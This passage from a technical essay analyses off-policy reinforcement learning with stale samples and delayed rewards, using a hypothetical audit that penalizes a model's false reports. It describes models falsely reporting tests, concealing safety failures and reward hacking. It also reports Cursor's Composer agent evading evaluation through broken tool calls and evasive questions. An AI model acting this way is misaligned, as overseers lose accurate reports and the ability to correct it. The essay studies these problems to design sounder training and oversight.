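Because of the last term, a change that reduces one error can make the total worse, depending on the other error. Noise behaves similarly, since the squared weight multiplies the variance of the advantage. Hu and colleagues tested combinations of settings at lags of 8, 12 and 16 updates. With a narrow masking range, widening the range for the advantage correction improved accuracy, and with a wide masking range it reduced accuracy. (They describe a narrower range as a stronger correction in both cases, although a range of zero width for the advantage restores the uncorrected estimate.)

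In the main comparison, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved mathematics problems with a code interpreter, at a lag of up to 8 updates. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions that it could research in Wikipedia, at a lag of up to 14 updates.

| Method | Mathematics with tools | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.63 | 37.40 |
| V-trace | 45.35 | 37.80 |
| Token masking with one answer per question | 47.85 | 39.77 |
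| AReaL | 48.26 | 41.80 |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.11 | 40.80 |
| COPC | 50.29 | 44.57 |

The scores are average accuracies in percent over five mathematics tests and seven search tests. COPC beat AReaL, the best of the other asynchronous methods, by 2.03 points in mathematics and 2.77 in search. Removing only the advantage correction lowered its scores by 2.18 and 3.77 points, so masking alone does not explain the result. In search, COPC remained stable, while most of the other methods collapsed late in training and COPC without the advantage correction declined sharply.

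These are single scores without error ranges, and a two-point difference between training runs could be partly luck. The search comparison is more convincing because a collapse is harder to explain as noise. V-trace also corrects advantages, yet it did little better than PPO in search. The shrinking product may be one reason, though the experiment did not isolate it.

Hu and colleagues also trained the mathematics model with lags of up to 64 updates, and its final accuracy on one test, the 2025 AIME, was about the same as at a lag of 8. At their default learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the product of lag and learning rate would be 20 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed under plain GRPO. They did not try these longer lags for search, where most of the other methods had already failed at a much smaller lag.

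### An objective that does not assume fresh samples

All of these methods start from a gradient that is correct for fresh samples and then repair it. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, start from a different problem. Their method, OAPL, looks for the policy with the highest reward after a charge for moving away from the policy that generated the samples:

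$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $y$ is a whole answer and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. To find the solution, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Writing $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in terms of $\pi^*$ turns the quantity to be maximized into

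$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only if the two policies are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Taking the logarithm of its definition gives

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} = R(y) - V^*, \qquad V^* = \beta \ln Z.$$

Everything on the right comes from stored data. $V^*$ depends only on answers from the old policy, so the program can estimate it from a group of stored answers to the same question. OAPL then adjusts the current policy to make the two sides match, by minimizing

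$$\sum_y \left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \big(R(y) - \hat V^*\big)\right)^2.$$

If the estimate of $V^*$ is right, this sum is zero at $\pi^*$ whichever answers the program uses, so the answers need not come from the current policy, though they must still cover the ones that matter. The ratio of a long answer does not cause the usual trouble, because the sum uses the ratio's logarithm. In the 1,000-token example, that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.58, and no answer dominates the batch.

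For the audit, take a $\beta$ of 1 and an old policy that filed false reports half the time. The target $\pi^*$ then files them 27% of the time. The multiplier on a stored false report, which takes the place of the advantage, is

$$R - V^* - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

The multiplier on the stored false report is −0.62 if the policy has not changed. If the probability of a false report has risen to 0.9, the multiplier is −1.21, so the penalty gets stronger as false reports become more common. But if the probability has fallen to 0.1, the multiplier is +0.99, and training on the stored report makes false reports more likely again, because the objective pulls the policy toward the best modest improvement on the old policy, even if it has already improved more than that.

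OAPL avoids this in practice by discarding all stored samples whenever the generator gets new weights. Ritter and colleagues also used a much smaller $\beta$ in front of the log ratio (0.01 or 0.001 in their mathematics settings) than in the estimate of $V^*$, so their objective no longer has exactly the solution derived above. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, the log ratio of the whole report would have to reach −100 to cancel an advantage of −1. That averages only −0.1 per token in a 1,000-token report, and a year of other training might well produce it.

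In the mathematics experiments, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with OAPL and gave the generator new weights every 50 updates. Averaged over three runs, OAPL scored higher on three sets of competition problems than GRPO with importance weights, even though GRPO's samples were at most one update old. OAPL also learned steadily when the interval was 100 updates.

The code experiments used much older samples. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to every programming problem in a training set, and the researchers removed the problems it had never solved. They then trained the model on the stored answers for about 400 updates without generating new ones. The improved model then answered 4,000 of the problems again, and training continued on those answers for four passes.

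The resulting model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, a public coding model that other researchers trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 generated answers and DeepCoder about 650,000 (or 580,000 if its shorter early answers count as half). Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so the comparison uses their own lower measurement. They also chose, from four saved versions of their model, the one that scored highest on the test. DeepCoder's training differed in other ways besides the age of the samples, so the comparison shows that very old samples can produce a competitive model, but not how much their age helped or hurt.

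### A mismatch that exists without any lag

Part of the difference between the recorded and the current probabilities may come from the mismatch between generation and training software that Han and Hu describe, not from old weights. Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two effects by running the training software once more with the generator's old weights. If $q$ is the probability that the generator recorded, the log ratio splits exactly:

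$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{q} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{q}.$$

The training software computes both $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ here. The first term on the right is due to training since the sample was generated, and the second is due to the software. With a low-precision generator, the software term stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout training, while the term due to old weights grew about a hundredfold.

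Low-precision and stale generators need different corrections. Score centering subtracts the average update that the generator's probabilities would give at each point in the text. On arithmetic puzzles, it reached 46.5% accuracy with the low-precision generator, the same as training on fresh, full-precision samples, but only 12.2% with a stale generator. Combining it with importance weights gave 46.0% with the low-precision generator and 32.0% with the stale one.

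Replacing the training software during the year could change the software term for a stored report, because the mismatch between the new version's probabilities and the recorded ones might be larger or smaller. An audit system that kept the old weights as well as the token probabilities could measure this mismatch before applying a penalty.

### Slow generation and late verdicts

The successes support the narrower part of the claim about delay. Samples that were hundreds of updates old still improved the models, and whether training succeeded at a given lag depended on how the program handled the change in policy. The stored code answers are the closest match to a report that waits for its audit. If the researchers had waited six months before training on those answers, starting from the same weights, every calculation would have been the same.

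In these studies, however, a program could check the mathematics and coding answers as soon as the model finished them, so delayed rewards did not cause the lag. It arose because generation was slow or because the researchers deliberately reused old samples. Even the waiting staleness that Li, Ling and colleagues measured came from finished answers waiting for the learner to process them.

In the experiments, the updates made between generating a sample and training on it taught the same task with the same reward, so the policy mostly moved in a direction that the old samples also supported. During a year-long audit, the updates would come from other tasks, and some might reward the very behavior that the auditors later penalize. The policy would then have moved the opposite way by the time the verdicts arrived, and the corrections that mask large ratios would discard many of them.

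These lags are also short compared with a year's delay. The coding model ended 400 updates away from its stored answers, while a model that receives 10,000 updates a year would end 25 times as many updates away from its old reports. The stored probabilities would show directly how far the policy had moved. Under the same simple assumptions as before, the effective sample size for 1,000-token reports stays above one half only if the standard deviation of the token log ratios is below about 0.026. Auditors could check this at any time during the year, because they would need the stored reports and the current model but no verdicts.

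Rare audits would also be a problem for GRPO and OAPL because they compare several scored answers to the same prompt. If the model wrote eight reports on each job and auditors checked one report in twenty, most jobs would have no verdict and very few would have two or more. Methods with a value network, such as COPC, need only one scored report per job, but the network would also have to learn from late verdicts.

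An experiment on delayed rewards would need to withhold the scores of some answers while the model trained on an unrelated task, then release them. A second copy of the model would receive the same scores after the same delay, but with no training in between. If the off-policy corrections work for this kind of delay, the scores should improve both copies. If the copy that kept training improved less, the difference would measure the harm from policy staleness, separately from any effect of the delay itself.

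## A digit classifier and a token-reversal model with stale actors: what late penalties teach

A stale update can change behavior that nobody has judged. The probabilities of a policy's actions add up to 1, so a penalty on one action must raise the probability of at least one other. If the policy has changed since the recording, the penalty can also lower the probability of an action that no auditor reviewed.

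### A penalty on a report the model has stopped writing

Suppose the model can end a job with one of three reports. A plain report gives the results, a cautious report adds the model's doubts about them, and a false report claims a test that never took place. A year ago the model filed the false report half the time. Other training has since reduced that probability to 0.01, with 0.90 for the plain report and 0.09 for the cautious one. Then one of the old false reports receives a penalty of 1.

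The rule from the two-action example extends directly to three reports. With a learning rate of 1, which is much larger than a real one but makes the effect easy to see, the false report's logit falls by 0.99. Each of the other logits rises by its report's probability, 0.90 for plain and 0.09 for cautious. The softmax then gives new probabilities of about 0.956 for plain, 0.043 for cautious and 0.002 for false.

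In 1,000 reports, this update prevents about eight false ones and removes about half of the 90 cautious ones. Plain reports replace them, and 85% of the increase in plain reports comes from cautious ones, although no auditor had said anything about caution.

For a small step, an unpenalized action $j$ becomes more likely only if

$$\pi_j > \sum_k \pi_k^2 - \pi_F,$$

where $\pi_F$ is the probability of the penalized action. The right side is 0.81 here, and only the plain report exceeds it. This threshold rises as the policy concentrates on one action and as the penalized action gets rarer, and a year of other training may well do both.

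On the day of filing, the probabilities might have been 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. The threshold was then below zero. The same penalty would have cut false reports from 0.50 to 0.29 and left cautious ones at about 0.05.

The importance ratio of the old false report is 0.01/0.50, or 0.02. Weighted by that ratio, the late penalty barely changes the probabilities, which become 0.902, 0.089 and 0.010. A fresh penalty on such a rare action would have the same side effect as the uncorrected late one. But false reports make up only 1% of fresh reports and 50% of stored ones, so without correction the program applies the penalty fifty times too often.

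An update on a whole batch has a somewhat milder effect than an update on a single penalty. If the program averages over all the old reports and subtracts their mean reward, the stored cautious reports partly offset the penalties. A unit step then lowers the probability of the cautious report from 0.09 to 0.075, compared with 0.062 if only the penalties count.

### The squeezing effect in language models

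Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that a penalized answer always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other answers always becomes more likely. The changes in the remaining answers depend on the probabilities, but those that were already more likely generally gain probability. The effect is worst when the penalized answer was already unlikely.

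They looked for it in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The answers came from people or other models, so they were off-policy but not old. Over eight passes through 5,000 pairs, the rejected answers, the preferred answers and every rephrasing that the researchers tracked became less likely. Probability shifted to the model's own most likely tokens. The log-probability of a text made from the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63. Ordinary supervised training had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers by less, from −130 to −90.

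A string of the model's most likely tokens isn't necessarily a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some models start repeating phrases after such training. They propose training the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, which makes the rejected ones less unlikely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those from the usual procedure in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. This method would be a poor fit for an audit system, since it would mean teaching the model to file false reports before penalizing them.

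Later work finds the effect in other kinds of training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the effect in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected answers whose loss is already small but whose gradient is still large. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis of negative gradients to GRPO.

### Why an uncorrected penalty does not stop

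Repeated late penalties have a further problem. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, without any off-policy correction. If rewards are 1 and −1 and the trajectories come from an old policy, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that it in effect maximizes

$$\sum_{\text{successes}} \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(\tau) \;-\; \sum_{\text{failures}} \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

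The second sum has no limit, because each hundredfold reduction in a failure's probability raises its contribution by the same amount, whether from 1 to 0.01 or from 0.01 to 0.0001. With fresh data, the pressure to reduce the probability ends when the policy stops making the mistake and so stops producing examples of it, but with a stored batch the pressure continues because the old examples are still there.

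Their method, TOPR, gives every success a weight of 1 and every failure the weight

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\right).$$

TOPR shrinks the penalty as the policy becomes less likely to repeat the behavior, but it gives a success full weight however unlikely that success has become. Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with 16 stored answers to each of about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems. TOPR kept improving, whereas uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, with most of its answers degenerate by the end.

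Training on the failures still helped. A model trained only on the correct answers was stable but substantially less accurate, and accuracy was highest when successes had only 10 to 20% of the effective weight. However, these answers came from the model as it was at the start of a single pass, so many of the failures were probably mistakes it still made. A year-old report is less likely to describe a mistake the model still makes.

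*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance in asynchronous training of language models. The advantages in a group of answers add up to zero, but their loss terms may not, because the loss multiplies each advantage by the answer's negative log-probability under the current policy. Suppose a success has an advantage of 1 and a current probability of 0.9, while a failure has an advantage of −1 and a current probability of 0.01. Their loss terms have sizes of about 0.1 and 4.6, so the failure dominates.

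### A rule that damps surprising failures

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, tests a rule that does without the old policy's probabilities. It measures how surprising an action is to the current policy by its negative log-probability, or surprisal, and multiplies the usual gradient by

$$w = \sigma\big(-A \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

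where $A$ is the advantage. (The full rule divides the product by a temperature, which is 1 in the main experiments.) For an advantage of 1 the weight works out to $1/(1+\pi)$, and for an advantage of −1 to $\pi/(1+\pi)$. A success with a current probability of 0.01 therefore keeps 99% of its update and a failure keeps 1%. For an action that the policy nearly always takes, the weight is close to one half either way.

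*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) introduced the rule and calls unlikely failures "blunders" and unlikely successes "breakthroughs". The policy already avoids blunders, so making them even less likely gains little. Making a breakthrough more likely helps the policy find a success it would otherwise miss, and also produces more examples to learn from.

The later paper's first test uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A small network guesses the digit in each image, and its only feedback is whether the guess was right. The guesses come from an actor, a copy of the network whose weights are up to 1,000 updates old. The baseline is the current network's probability of the correct digit. All methods use the same network, learning rate and batches of 100 images, and each result is an average over 30 runs.

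| Method | Error after 10,000 updates, actor 1,000 updates old |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE without correction | 90% |
| Exact importance weighting | about 8% |
| Osband's rule | about 2% |

With ten digits, random guessing gives an error of 90%. REINFORCE got sharply worse once the actor was more than three updates old.

For the first 1,000 updates, the actor is the untrained network, which picks each digit about one time in ten. Suppose the learner already gives an image's correct digit a probability of 0.95. A correct guess by the actor then has an advantage of 0.05, a wrong guess has an advantage of −0.95, and about nine guesses in ten are wrong. Nearly the whole uncorrected gradient therefore consists of penalties on digits the learner now rarely picks.

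Osband points out that in a single decision, penalizing a wrong answer still tends to help the right one. But each penalty also pushes in directions unrelated to the right answer. In a finite batch those pushes do not cancel, and the resulting noise causes the damage. When MNIST actors were 1,000 updates behind, REINFORCE's updates had no correlation with the ideal direction. For a simplified problem with advantages of one half and minus one half, Osband proves that the rule multiplies a failure's contribution to this noise by at most the failure's current probability. If that probability is 0.01, the contribution shrinks to at most 1% of its original size.

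Exact importance weighting is correct on average but wastes much of the data. In the example above, almost all the weight falls on the one guess in ten that is correct, which has a ratio of 9.5. On a hard image, where the learner gives the correct digit a probability of only 0.01, a correct guess by the old actor has a ratio of just 0.1, even though it is what the learner needs. Osband's rule gives that guess a weight of 0.99.

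Only part of the rule's lead is due to staleness. Even with no delay, importance weighting had an error of about 3%, while Osband's rule stayed at or below 2% at every delay. The earlier paper also found an advantage on fresh data. But the gap grew from about one percentage point to six as the delay increased, and that growth is what bears on late penalties.

### The same old data without penalties

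The result for REINFORCE reverses if the baseline is zero. A correct guess then has an advantage of 1 and a wrong guess has 0, so wrong guesses produce no update. Over the same range of delays, uncorrected REINFORCE did about as well as Osband's rule, and importance weighting did worse than REINFORCE. This is some of the clearest evidence that penalties are what make old data harmful, because removing them made training work with actors just as old as before and without any correction.

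A designer could apply this to the audit by scoring true reports 1 and false ones 0, instead of 0 and −1, and using no baseline. The program would then learn from the true old reports instead of the false ones.

AsymRE, a method from Meta, makes a milder change by lowering the baseline by some amount $\delta$. The effect is easy to see by splitting the multiplier:

$$\big(r - (\bar r - \delta)\big)\log\pi_\theta(y) = (r-\bar r)\log\pi_\theta(y) + \delta \log\pi_\theta(y).$$

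The last term rewards the policy for reproducing any stored answer. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore interprets AsymRE as REINFORCE plus imitation of an older policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets it the same way and adds that failures from another policy are "not particularly worth learning from".

For the audit, imitation is safe only in small amounts. If half the old reports are false, lowering the baseline by 0.5 raises the advantage of false reports from −0.5 to 0 and that of true reports from +0.5 to 1. Lowering it further would reward the false reports.

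Favoring successes also lowered scores on competition mathematics. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO on old samples. AsymRE had the higher average over seven tests, 48.4 against 46.4, but it scored lower on all three sets of AMC and AIME problems, for example 14.2 against 18.5 on the 2025 AIME, possibly because a model rarely solves such problems and so must learn about them mostly from failures.

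### Reversing a sequence of tokens

Osband's second task is closer to writing a report, because one early mistake spoils what follows. A small transformer with about 100,000 parameters reads ten tokens and must output them in reverse. Its reward is the share of tokens it gets right before the first mistake. For a delay of $D$, each actor runs on weights drawn at random from the latest $D+1$ versions, so the average lag is $D/2$. The comparison methods were PPO, importance weighting with the exact probabilities, and PMPO, which uses only the sign of the advantage.

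With a delay of 30 updates, Osband's rule brought the error close to zero within 1,000 updates, while the other methods stalled at errors about ten times as high. The rule outperformed the others at every delay tested, up to 300 updates. Even with a delay of 100, it did better than any other method did with a delay of 1.

That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds because it partly measures how fast each method learns. The other methods had not mastered the task after 1,000 updates even with almost no delay. Osband also measured the error on the actors, not on the learner, so a longer delay raises the measured error somewhat just because the actors run older versions of the model, which are worse at the task.

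Another variant tested whether the model could learn from rare successes. The sequences had five tokens, only a perfect answer earned a positive reward, and partial progress was penalized. The program inserted a perfect answer from outside the model once every 1,000 episodes on average. Only Osband's rule made meaningful progress at that rate. PPO and PMPO needed perfect answers in at least about one of every 100 episodes.

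When Osband combined a delay of 30 with these rare successes, occasional garbage output and some random rewards, the model trained with the rule learned to reverse sequences of up to about 13 tokens in 10,000 updates. With PMPO it reached about 8, and with PPO about 5.

Osband describes all of these experiments as controlled diagnostics. They isolate one mechanism at a time in small models, and none runs a full asynchronous system or trains a language model. The rule is also deliberately biased, and the theory describes that bias only for a single choice among fixed options. For a model that writes thousand-token reports, the experiments suggest a mechanism but give no usable numbers.

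### Abandoned habits and rare, grave reports

A late penalty for a habit the model has already abandoned is therefore mostly noise. The model now files hardly any false reports, so the penalty can prevent few of them, and it may disturb behavior that was fine.

A late reward works differently from a late penalty. Suppose the model once admitted, unprompted, that one of its earlier results was wrong. It has since almost stopped making such admissions, and auditors now confirm that this one was correct. Let the admission replace the false report in the three-action policy, with a probability of 0.01. A reward of 1 at full weight raises that probability to 0.057, while weighting the reward by the importance ratio of 0.02 would leave it at about 0.010. The full reward also nearly doubles the probability of the cautious report, to 0.17, but these side effects spread probability out instead of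 concentrating it.

The objection to damping is that a rare false report can matter the most. A model might conceal a serious safety failure in one report in a thousand. Because that concealment is surprising, Osband's rule would weight a penalty of 1 for it by about 0.001. The argument that further pressure gains little assumes that the remaining concealments are harmless. Halving their probability would prevent 500 of them over a million reports.

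Raising the penalty weakens the update, because the advantage is inside the gate. Doubling the penalty to 2 reduces the weight to about 0.000001 and makes the update about 500 times weaker. Osband recommends keeping advantages close to 1 in size. This avoids the extreme case, but it also prevents a grave falsehood from counting for much more than a trivial one.

The rule uses only the current probability, so it treats an action the model used to take often but has since dropped the same way as one that was always rare. An audit system that has stored the old probabilities can distinguish the two. The table gives each method's weight for an advantage of 1 or −1.

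| Method | Penalty, act fell from 0.50 to 0.01 | Penalty, act was always at 0.01 | Reward, act fell from 0.50 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without correction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact importance ratio | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| TOPR | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Osband's rule | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

TOPR suits an audit best in these three cases. It drops the penalty for the abandoned habit and keeps both the penalty for the rare, serious report and the reward. But it depends on the ratio of the whole report, which is unreliable for long texts.

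TOPR and Osband's rule share another risk because both strongly reinforce surprising successes. An unlikely action that earns a high reward through luck, a checker's mistake or reward hacking looks just like a discovery, a problem Osband calls "false delight." If auditors mistakenly approve a well-hidden falsehood, these methods reinforce it at nearly full strength. Osband reports that the rule fails abruptly once the noise in a bad action's reward is about as large as the action's true disadvantage, while ordinary policy gradients degrade gradually. A designer who gives late rewards full weight should therefore check them more carefully than late penalties.

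### Diversity and earlier skills

The squeezing effect suggests that old data should make a model's output less varied, and some evidence from language models supports this. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and varied the number of off-policy updates. More off-policy updates lowered the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, and its answers became more alike. Lower entropy also went with less varied answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

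But staleness is not the only cause of entropy loss. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) finds that many policy-gradient methods reduce entropy as a normal part of training, and that even numerical precision affects how much. Models trained with the paper's methods for preserving entropy performed better and remained easier to train on later tasks.

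*REGEN* (2026) found a case in which old data did better. It compared a student model trained on stored answers from the reinforcement learning of specialist models with a student trained on its own fresh answers. The student trained on fresh answers lost entropy, as its teacher had, while the one trained on stored answers was better at solving a problem at least once in several attempts, provided that the researchers removed duplicates from the store. Old samples can thus preserve variety that the current policy has lost, at least when the student learns from them offline instead of through continued reinforcement learning.

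How well a model keeps its earlier skills seems to depend more on the source of the training data than on the presence of penalties. *RL's Razor* separated the two by training with and without negative examples, both on the model's own current answers and on fixed outside ones. Models trained on their own current answers forgot less, whether or not the training included negative examples. So although removing the penalties rescued the digit classifier, it would not necessarily protect a language model's earlier skills.

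*Retaining by Doing* found that somewhat stale answers, sampled asynchronously or only at the start of each pass through the data, could also limit forgetting efficiently. A year-old report falls between such answers and text from outside, because the model once wrote it but might not write it now. If forgetting depends on how far training moves the policy, as *RL's Razor* suggests, the danger is that such reports pull the model toward or away from behavior it has already left behind.

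## Code suggestions and forecasts: outcomes that take hours or months

Old trajectories are a problem only if the policy has changed since it produced them, so a designer can avoid the problem by keeping the policy fixed until the rewards arrive. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this when it trains models on its users' reactions. Developers of forecasting models instead take events that have already happened, sometimes months ago, and have the current model make new predictions from information that was available before each event.

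### Two hours between versions

While a programmer types, Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains the model on these reactions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

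$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does better to show nothing when that chance is below one in four. The reward that Cursor actually uses also allows for the size of a suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

A user probably reacts to a suggestion within seconds. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system for an open-source editor plugin, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't accepted it within ten seconds. Deploying a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collecting enough reactions to it takes much longer. In 2025, this took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours, even though Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

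As Jain explains, the next update waits for these reactions so that its samples come from the current policy. A suggestion can therefore be almost two hours old when the program learns from it and still have a policy lag of zero.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 in the same situations and users would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Training seems mainly to have removed suggestions that users didn't want, as the reward was designed to do. Cursor did not compare this with training on immediate reactions, so the result does not show how much the delay hurt training. But reactions up to two hours old were still informative enough to change the model's behavior.

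### Hours without lag and minutes with it

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Users typically respond to an edit within an hour. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions, turns the responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new checkpoint for regressions before deploying it. As of March 2026, the cycle took about five hours.

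Cursor wants the data to be "fully or almost fully on-policy" because user feedback is noisy even when the data is on-policy, and each update needs a large batch of it. Jackson and colleagues also give as a reason that they expect older data to make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps, but they report no experiment that tests this. In a randomized comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These improvements are small, and the company published them without error ranges.

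Cursor also accepts stale data when it trains Composer on simulated coding sessions before release. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about Composer 2, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that this training runs asynchronously. A session may last five to ten minutes or longer, and the learner produces new weights every five to fifteen minutes, so the policy can change before a session ends. Dzhulgakov guesses that training might lose "a few percent" as a result, which the team more than recovers by keeping all its processors busy.

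A simulated session can therefore be stale after ten minutes, while a user's reaction is still fresh after an hour. Keeping the policy fixed wastes less computing time with users than in simulation, because the processors that generate the data are serving customers anyway. Each update also needs a large batch, so much of the wait for feedback overlaps with the time needed to collect data.

### Actions that escape a verdict

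Composer twice learned to escape bad rewards by avoiding evaluation. In one case, Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, and the agent began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training never rewarded broken calls directly, but penalties for valid calls on hard tasks probably made broken ones more likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

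In the other case, part of the reward depended on the agent's edits. The agent could not be penalized for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Both cases are relevant to an audit that drops reports it cannot check. If auditors discard every report with missing logs, penalties for checkable false reports could teach the model not to keep logs. Counting missing logs as a failed audit would remove that incentive. A model might also learn to write reports too vague to be false, and preventing this would require rewarding definite, true statements.

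### Old questions, new forecasts

Feedback on a forecast can take weeks or months, too long to keep a policy unchanged between updates. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) instead collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved on Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned about the question and produced a probability, which the program could score immediately because it already had the outcome.

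The reward was the negative Brier score,

$$R = -(\hat p - y)^2,$$

where $\hat p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 otherwise. Without the minus sign this is the Brier score itself, for which lower is better and 0.25 is what a forecaster gets by always answering 50%.

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. In a larger experiment, the researchers added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. The main runs took about three days each on eight processors, regardless of how long the events had taken to resolve.

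Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half of a group's forecasts are 0.9 and half are 1. If the event happens, the forecast of 1 gets 0.01 more reward. If it does not, the forecast of 0.9 gets 0.19 more, so 0.9 is better on average. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are 1 and −1 in both cases. The forecast of 1 then has an advantage of 1 90% of the time and −1 otherwise, so training pushes the model toward certainty. In the experiment, 39.3% of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when the researchers left out the division. Their best model used ReMax, which subtracts a baseline without dividing.

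Later work uses the same approach with larger models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions. They also used GRPO without the division, and chose a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident errors more severely. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with the Brier reward.

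| Model | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | 38.6 | 45.8 |

The first two rows give Brier scores. The last row gives a score from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The trained 14-billion-parameter model combined seven forecasts per question, which accounts for part of its gain. It beat OpenAI's o1 (0.202), a leading reasoning model at the time, but not the Polymarket price (0.151). Combining seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B improved its score only to 0.239, so most of the gain in the second row came from training.

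In all three cases, the program learned from newly generated trajectories, so it didn't need to correct for the age of the outcome. It only needed the usual handling of small differences between the policy that generated a batch and the policy being trained on it.

### Keeping the outcome out of the forecast

Asking a question again works only if the model has not already learned the answer in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) calls a question clean if it resolves after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. If the question resolves earlier, the model may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it, and the reward would then reinforce recall.

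Mantic chose training questions whose resolution was "known to us but not to the model". *Future-as-Label* also reports that all its training events resolved after Qwen3's cutoff. However, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that Qwen3 has no official cutoff. When asked, the models usually give October 2023 or June 2024, but the weights came out only in April 2025. The training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* are dated between July 2024 and January 2025, so the model could have read about some of the outcomes. Chandak and colleagues tested their Qwen3 forecaster only on events from May 2025 onward.

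Training can also give the model the answer. In the Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues found that repeating questions led to severe overfitting because the model learned the outcomes. They therefore used each question only once, in chronological order, and dated every test forecast after the last training question resolved. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test tournament. The test questions were not in the training set, but background information for later training questions may have mentioned the test outcomes.

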